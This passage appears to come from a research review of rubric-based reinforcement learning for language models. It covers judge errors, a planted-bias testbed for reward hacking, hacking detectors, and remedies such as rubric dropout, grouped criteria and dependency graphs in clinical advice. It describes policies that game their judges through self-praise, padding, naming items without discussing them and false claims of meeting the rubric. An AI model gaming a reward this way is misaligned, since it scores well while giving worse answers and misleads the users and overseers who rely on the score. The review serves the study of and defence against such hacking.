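Deleting the required content lowered the credit GPT-4o mini gave by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did. For GPT-5.4 mini the difference was 25 points, so the newer judge depended more on the required content, but it still gave credit to most answers that lacked it. If GPT-5.5, which did the deleting, left any of that content in, the results make the judges look worse than they are.

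One such false credit can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, just as a missed item can. It can also lower the advantages of the other answers in the group, even though those answers haven't changed.

### Demanding evidence

An obvious remedy is to make the judge quote the text that earned the credit. For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini quote a supporting passage for each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. On the scientific questions, the distilled policies still scored higher than those prepared by imitation, by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

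A quotation check should catch cases where the judge credits content that the answer never stated. It helps less with half-met criteria and loose matches, because the judge can quote a real sentence that doesn't fully satisfy the criterion. Wang and colleagues used the check only for testing. A policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote.

Fan and Yoon made supporting evidence part of the training reward. For each criterion, their judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer satisfies the criterion, how fully it contains the required content, and how well the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. An answer scored 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content gets at most 0.1.

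With 4-billion-parameter policies, removing both these checks and a cap on unsupported claims in the whole answer lowered the HealthBench-Hard accuracy score by 1.22 points from 13.02, and the score on a dental X-ray test by 2.59 points from 26.35. MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training, and switching off both of these steps lowered the scores more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Rewriting could, for example, change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to credit by mistake.

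The case for MetaRubric as a whole is less clear. With the same small model, a GRPO variant without evidence checks scored slightly higher on HealthBench-Hard (13.28), and each setting had only one training run. The checks also depend on the judge they are meant to correct. If the judge marks an answer as having asked for the patient's location, it may give a high score for content too.

### Planting a bias in the judge

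In ordinary training, several faults in a judge can act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by planting a fault themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the normal rubric score whenever an answer has a chosen feature:

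$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

b is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased reward and also recorded the clean one. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

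Both signals mostly measure how common the feature has become, because the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The date therefore marks when the trick spreads, which may not be when quality starts to fall.

The table gives the starting step for each feature, with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in the others. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers.

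| Planted preference | Instruction following: start | Odds ratio | Health: start | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | No hacking | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

Within each subject, the policy learned to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it common enough for the policy to discover that it earns a bonus. Six cases are too few to establish this, and hacking might have appeared in the two settings without it if training had run longer.

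Self-praise did the most damage but took longest to appear, and a 300-step pilot run would have shown no sign of it. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3, while the one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, below the untrained model's 31.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 47.4, 36.1 and 42.8. In the instruction-following runs, however, the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without the bias (10.5 against 8.5), perhaps because the model that judges that benchmark also rates confident answers highly.

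Knowing when hacking began in each run also lets researchers test hacking detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads saved answers and scores, compares early ones with late ones, and narrows down when a suspicious habit began. Without seeing the clean reward, it dated the start to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking from a single planted bias, so the figures don't measure false alarms or performance when several biases act together.

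### Hiding part of the rubric

Xia and colleagues used rubric dropout only as a comparison for their own method. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests it as a defence against reward hacking, leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward and redrawing the selection at each step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

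On average, hiding criteria doesn't change what the reward favours. Suppose each criterion has a probability f of being hidden. Let δ_k be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus its group's average verdict, and let u be the sum of w_kδ_k, which is the answer's lead over its group before GRPO standardises it. The lead on the criteria that remain, ũ, then has

$$\operatorname{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\tilde u)=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

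Hiding criteria at random shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, and standardising removes that factor. But the lead varies more when it depends on one criterion than when it is spread across several. If an answer leads by 0.4 on a single criterion and half the criteria are hidden, its lead is 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.2. If it leads by 0.1 on each of four criteria, the standard deviation is only 0.1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the cause.

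The policies were Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reference judge that costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, graded their answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Best score, full rubric | Late score, full rubric | Late score, 30% hidden | Late score, 50% hidden |
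|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. With the 8B policy, hiding half of them also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited but the reference judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The gains were largest on criteria that required real content, such as comparing approaches or taking account of a patient's circumstances.

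Dropout slows hacking but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In every row of the table, the best score with the full rubric is higher than either late score with dropout. Stopping full-rubric training at its peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a reference judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap. Each result comes from one training run.

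Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which reduces that to 50%. It improved on ordinary dropout at every model size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the 8B policy's late medical score to 27.0, below the result with no intervention, perhaps because it increased the reward for criteria that the policy was already exploiting.

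Hiding criteria at random doesn't address the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. It probably does little about false claims of compliance either. A judge that accepts the claim "this response meets the rubric" may credit every criterion, so the claim would raise the reward whichever criteria remain.

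## Clinical advice: the same criteria combined in different ways

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed their medical policy's decline on rubrics that gave little weight to avoiding errors and padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which came out of an internship at ByteDance, tests the alternative explanation that adding up separate criteria does harm even when the criteria are sound. The researchers kept each rubric's wording fixed, varied how the reward combined the criteria, and trained a policy on each version.

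### Coverage and appropriateness

The main policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics. Each rubric had about 30 criteria, and a small model called Doubao-mini judged eight answers per prompt.

The researchers scored the finished policies on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. One of them requires a referral to emergency care to be clear and not buried in other text. None of the policies trained on the consensus criteria.

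| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Rubric-guided rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. One user in the test wrote only that their baby had a fever. The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the question, while the policy trained with ProRubric, the researchers' own method, met both in 5,277 characters.

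ProRubric groups and rewrites the criteria, but the rubric-guided rating came within 0.1 points of it on both measures without rewriting them. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the rubric-guided rating scored 47.6 for appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. Gunjal and colleagues had also found in 2025 that a rubric-guided rating trained a better medical policy than a weighted sum.

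Reinforcement learning lowered appropriateness under all of these rewards, at both model sizes. But a policy can gain coverage without losing appropriateness. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ready-made answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six samples, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Outside medicine, imitation lowered the larger model's science score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points, whereas ProRubric raised it by 7.

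The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned all these scores, and no clinician graded the trained policies' answers. On older answers that physicians had graded, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. On the same measure, the average physician scored 0.65 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71.

Two other judges also ranked the sum last among the rewards in the table, but their scores differed on how much harm it did. In the scores from Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 with the sum and to 77.8 with the rating. GPT-5.6-luna gave every model much lower scores and ranked the plain groups slightly above both the rating and ProRubric.

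It is also unclear whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, and both usually preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the sum. They disagreed about ProRubric's policy, which the untrained model beat in 33% of the decided comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80% of those judged by GPT-5.6-luna.

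### Easy criteria and hard ones

The researchers explain the sum's poor result by compensation: easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Let p_i be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and w_i the criterion's weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\operatorname{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising p_i by a given amount therefore adds the same reward no matter how hard the criterion is to meet or what else the answer gets wrong.

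One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident. An answer can earn the 8 points by repeating what the user wrote. Listing the warning signs takes medical knowledge and earns only 2 more points, so a policy can raise its reward faster by meeting criteria that only require repeating the prompt.

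The rate is fixed only when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. With graded scores, it also depends on the criterion's gain, which is the gap between the judge's scores for meeting and missing that criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measured how this affects the ranking of pairs of answers, with Mistral-7B as the judge. The judge's scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when differences in gain favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other answer.

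### Measuring the incentive before training

A designer can check for compensation without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how much each reward changed, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Rubric-guided rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
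| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, removing the key advice changed the reward no more than a paraphrase did. If the effects are additive, an answer that dropped the advice and named one extra item would gain 6.4 points. Naming an extra item raised the other rewards much less.

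The rating also fell when the answer recommended an unnecessary test, even though the rubric had no criterion against this. A judge giving a single rating can apply its own standards as well as the rubric's, while a fixed sum of criterion scores can only penalise faults listed in the rubric.

None of the rewards fell much when the key advice disappeared. If a group of criteria earns credit only when all of them are met, missing an important one should remove the whole group's credit. The untrained answers may have already failed most of those groups, in which case they had little credit to lose.

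### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric follows the way clinical protocols work, where doing well at one step doesn't excuse missing a requirement in another. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric into two to five groups that match phases of the consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding what the patient should do next. Let q_i be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. If I_k is the set of criteria in group k, the reward is

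$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i|$$

The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group, and the answer then receives the combined weight of those criteria.

Grouping changes how much each criterion pays. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, raising p_i changes the expected reward at the rate

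$$\Bigl(\prod_{j\neq i} p_j\Bigr)\,\frac{\tilde w_k}{W}$$

Here W is the combined weight of all the groups, and the product covers every criterion in group k except i.

If four equally weighted criteria make up a fifth of a rubric's weight, meeting each one always adds 0.05 to the reward under the plain sum. When they are grouped, meeting one adds an average of 0.146 if the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but only 0.005 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. Meeting an isolated easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing, while meeting the last missing criterion in a nearly complete group adds a lot.

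This also gives the policy little incentive to start on a group it usually fails, which may contain the hardest decision. The researchers found that their policies were more likely to complete groups that lacked only one criterion. But policies trained on the plain sum did the same, so the finding doesn't confirm that the formula directed the learning.

In the chest-pain example from the start of the report, the referral to emergency care and the reason for it could form one group, with a weight of 1.7 out of 2.3. The two practical tips could form another, with a weight of 0.6.

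| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | referral, reason | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| B | referral, both tips | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| C | reason, both tips | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| D | referral only | 0.43 | 0 |

C doesn't include a referral to emergency care, and grouping removes the credit it had earned for its explanation. But grouping also removes B's credit for its referral, so B and C now tie. C still beats D because the group scores are still added together, and the tips earn credit whether or not the answer contains the referral.

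ProRubric handles cases like this by adding a failure clause to each group. If an answer meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, the group fails regardless of what else the answer contains. If the tips had a clause that required the answer to send the user to emergency care, C would score 0 and tie with D instead of beating it, while B would keep its 0.26.

Under ProRubric, passing some groups can still make up for failing others. ProRubric divides the car-accident rubric into recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the rest scores 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that ProRubric only reduces the number of units that can make up for one another.

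### What the variants show about the formula

Appropriateness was about the same (36.3) when the judge graded each group on a four-point scale as when every criterion in a group had to hold, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be what helped. Merging the whole rubric into a single group also gave about the same appropriateness, 36.9, but lowered coverage to 33.5. With only one verdict per answer, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the policy often had nothing to learn from.

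Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The researchers removed the clauses by searching for typical phrases, so some probably remained.

The training judge returned one verdict on each group of criteria, even in the version that kept the original wording, rather than separate verdicts for a program to multiply together. The comparison therefore keeps the criteria fixed but changes how they are judged, and part of the gain may come from having the judge consider related criteria together.

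Multiplying separate verdicts could have worked much worse than it did. If a judge recognises each met criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group would pass only 43% of the time.

### Ruling out other causes

Length does not seem to be the cause, although the trained answers were several times longer than the untrained ones. When the researchers halved the response limit for the weighted sum, its answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. When both policies generated new answers with a limit of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the weighted sum's in 83% of the decided medical comparisons.

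Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model's word probabilities. At the strongest of three settings, it raised the sum's appropriateness to 49.3 but cut its coverage gain from 5.5 points to 1.8, so the improvement in appropriateness came mostly from the policy learning less. The penalty worked better with ProRubric. At the middle setting, appropriateness was 48.0 and the policy kept almost half of its coverage gain. At the strongest setting, ProRubric led the sum by 4.3 points, short of the 5-point minimum the researchers had set in advance.

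Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicate items, and turned criteria about needless tests into small penalties. The appropriateness score was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original sum. If the criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight from about 14% to about 38%, so the others could still outweigh them. This is evidence against the claim that designers can control an itemised reward through its weights, at least when a rubric has thirty items.

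Stopping early wouldn't have prevented most of the damage. In repeat runs tested every 50 steps, appropriateness under the sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first check. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at that point, though it ended at 35.3.

The controls do not show how much the training judge contributed, because the researchers changed the judge that scored the finished policies but not the one that supplied the reward. In the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite credited 27.5% of the positive consensus criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training on the sum, this rose to between 44% and 46%. The policy may have learned to exploit mistakes that the Doubao models share, as Mahmoud and colleagues' policies learned to exploit their weaker judge's mistakes.

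### Length and false content in other clinical tests

*KMed-31B Technical Report* also compares the weighted sum with a rubric-guided rating, but for training a much larger clinical model. The table gives the model's scores after 200 training steps on two HealthBench tests, one of difficult questions and one of conversations with clinicians. GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

| Test | Weighted sum | Rubric-guided rating |
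|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The sum produced higher raw scores, but its answers grew to about twice the length, and after adjusting for length, the rating scored higher. By step 200, the policy trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, against 72.9% for the policy trained on the rating. The report suggests that an overall rating stops rising once further detail no longer changes the judge's opinion, while a sum still rises with each additional criterion the answer meets.

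The results support the rating if a reader would penalise length as heavily as the adjustment does. The ByteDance experiment gives a different reason to prefer the rating. The two rewards produced answers of nearly equal length there, but answers from the model trained on the rating scored almost 11 points higher for appropriateness. NAVER, which built KMed-31B, trained most of its configurations only once, but gaps this large are less likely than small ones to be due to chance.

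NAVER chose the judge's single rating when training with rubrics written in advance, but went back to a weighted sum for the final stage of training. In that stage, a model wrote a new rubric for each question after comparing the policy's current answers with answers from four other models. The stage raised the HealthBench Hard score by 3.07 points, before any adjustment for length.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) changes the verdicts instead of the formula. Its judge gives negative credit when an answer gets the content of a criterion wrong, whereas ordinary yes-or-no verdicts treat wrong and missing statements alike. Policies trained with yes-or-no verdicts earned higher rewards than those trained with negative credit (0.780 to 0.802, against about 0.752) but averaged lower on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). The paper's explanation is that a longer answer can earn credit for more criteria even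 if some of the added material is false. With negative credit, false additions can lower the reward.

### Science, conversation and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for three more subjects to test whether the sum did the same harm outside medicine. It used a broader measure of appropriateness, with the same four criteria for every subject. An answer should deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones.

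| Subject | Untrained | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In conversation, the rubric-guided rating beat the sum by more than five points in each of three runs and came close to ProRubric. In science, it recovered only 0.5 to 3.2 points, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric. Grouping the original science criteria, or rewriting them one by one, also recovered little, so the benefit seems to have required both grouping and rewriting.

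The researchers suggest that science criteria overload the judge when it considers them together, because many require a response to derive a result, not just mention it. The science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria, so the length of the list can't be the problem.

The judges disagreed on whether the science policy got worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the trained policy almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided comparisons. The trained policy's answers covered more but were more repetitive, and repetition accounts for a quarter of the score under the four criteria. For a literature question, a reader may want the extra material. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

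The sum did no harm on writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why. The writing rubrics gave almost no points for naming an item without developing it, so the model would have had one less easy way to raise its reward. But adding unrequested material still earned 18.9 points, close to the 22.7 it earned in medicine. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, so it may have had more room to improve there.

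### Making credit depend on other criteria

Another remedy keeps a separate verdict for each criterion but records which criteria depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv and colleagues) defines false credit propagation as counting a reward or penalty when the condition that justifies it is absent. An answer might earn credit for using evidence even though its basic facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical caveat even though it gave no medical advice. This can happen even when every verdict is correct.

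The paper's method, GEAR, links the criteria in a graph before training. If a criterion's weak prerequisite fails, the criterion keeps 60% of its credit, and if a strong prerequisite fails, it keeps 20%. A third kind of link marks a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances, and removes all its credit or penalty when those circumstances are absent. With p_i as the judge's score for criterion i, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

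$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The product covers every criterion j that i depends on, and λ_ji is the share of credit that i keeps if j fails. The reward is the usual weighted sum of these adjusted scores.

Suppose the referral is a strong prerequisite for the other three criteria in the chest-pain example. The criteria C meets have a total weight of 1.3, but without the referral they count for only 0.26, so C's reward falls from 0.57 to 0.11. The other answers' rewards stay at 0.74, 0.70 and 0.43. D now ranks above C, which it did not under the plain sum or the two groups.

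The adjustment is also gradual. If the judge gives the referral in A an uncertain score of 0.5, the explanation keeps 60% of its credit and A's reward is 0.40. A hard gate, which removes all dependent credit when a prerequisite fails, would have to treat the referral as either present or absent.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies three times with each formula, using the same rubrics and the same small training judge, Qwen3-8B. The scores are averages over tests in medicine, writing and law.

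| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistaken verdict could erase credit for several good criteria. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the credit that answers had rightly earned on dependent criteria, compared with 65% for GEAR. ByteDance's all-or-nothing groups did better than a sum, but the judge gave each group a single verdict, so an error on one item wouldn't always have failed the rest of the group.

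The links seem to matter. The HealthBench score was 62.9 with the correct links but 55.8 when the researchers rewired them at random, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. People who compared 250 pairs of answers preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference, though they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical advice was correct.

GEAR's results don't show that it would beat a rubric-guided rating, because the comparison didn't include one. The HealthBench score is also a measure of coverage, so it doesn't show whether GEAR would have prevented the fall in appropriateness.

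### Missing criteria or a poor formula

Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and ByteDance's imply different remedies. If the rubric leaves out something important, adding the missing criterion should help even when the reward is a plain sum. If the problem is the sum, combining the same criteria differently should produce a better policy. Both predictions held in the ByteDance experiments.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them gives the clearest evidence against the sum. Appropriateness ranged from 31.9 to 38.8 in the three grouped runs and from 24.3 to 28.4 in the three runs with the sum. The average gain of 8.9 points recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost with the sum. The rating and ProRubric recovered slightly more, but they test the formula less cleanly, because a judge giving an overall rating can penalise faults that the rubric omits and ProRubric's failure clauses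 add conditions.

The researchers also tried adding one criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user.

| Reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Rubric-guided rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With the plain sum, the extra criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. It also improved results with the rating and with ProRubric, so the gains from a fuller rubric and from a better way of combining the criteria largely add up. The extra criterion resembles what the consensus criteria check, so this is a favourable test, and the researchers don't count the criterion as part of ProRubric.

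The training judge applied the new criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers and rated 52% of them unjustified. The criterion probably worked by discouraging padding. Adding rubric terms to an answer raised the failure rate from 54% to 82%, while deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57%.

The wording of the criteria also explains part of GEAR's advantage. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same prerequisites into the text of each criterion and used an ordinary weighted sum, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, just over half of the improvement achieved with GEAR, which scored 73.3.
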